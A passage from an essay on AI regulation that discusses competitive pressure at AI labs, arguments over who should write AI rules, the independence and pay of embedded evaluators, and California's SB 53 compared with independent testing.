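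Coxon saw a version of this problem inside Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that could help justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that, in his account, researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. People can sincerely believe in the hazards and still base their decisions on what they expect competitors to do.

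### Whether the policy is right

Timothy Noah, a New Republic columnist, separates the merits of regulation from the motives of the people asking for it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, worries that large companies have no need to capture rules they created. Both objections concern who writes the rules, and a lawmaker could address them by taking the idea of mandatory testing from Amodei and the thresholds from someone else.

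Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is useful in the same way, whatever one thinks of Amodei. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas evaluators invited by Anthropic can stay only as long as Anthropic likes. Pay is also a problem, since Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that would soon apply for jobs at the company they are judging, and those who earn as much would probably depend on the same funders. A law could solve the access problem, but Congress would still have to find the money to pay people the companies want to hire.

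A leader's sincerity matters more under some rules than others. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, so the public depends on the developer to write a good one. If an independent tester examines the model and a regulator can block it, the law can work even when the chief executive doesn't believe his own warnings.
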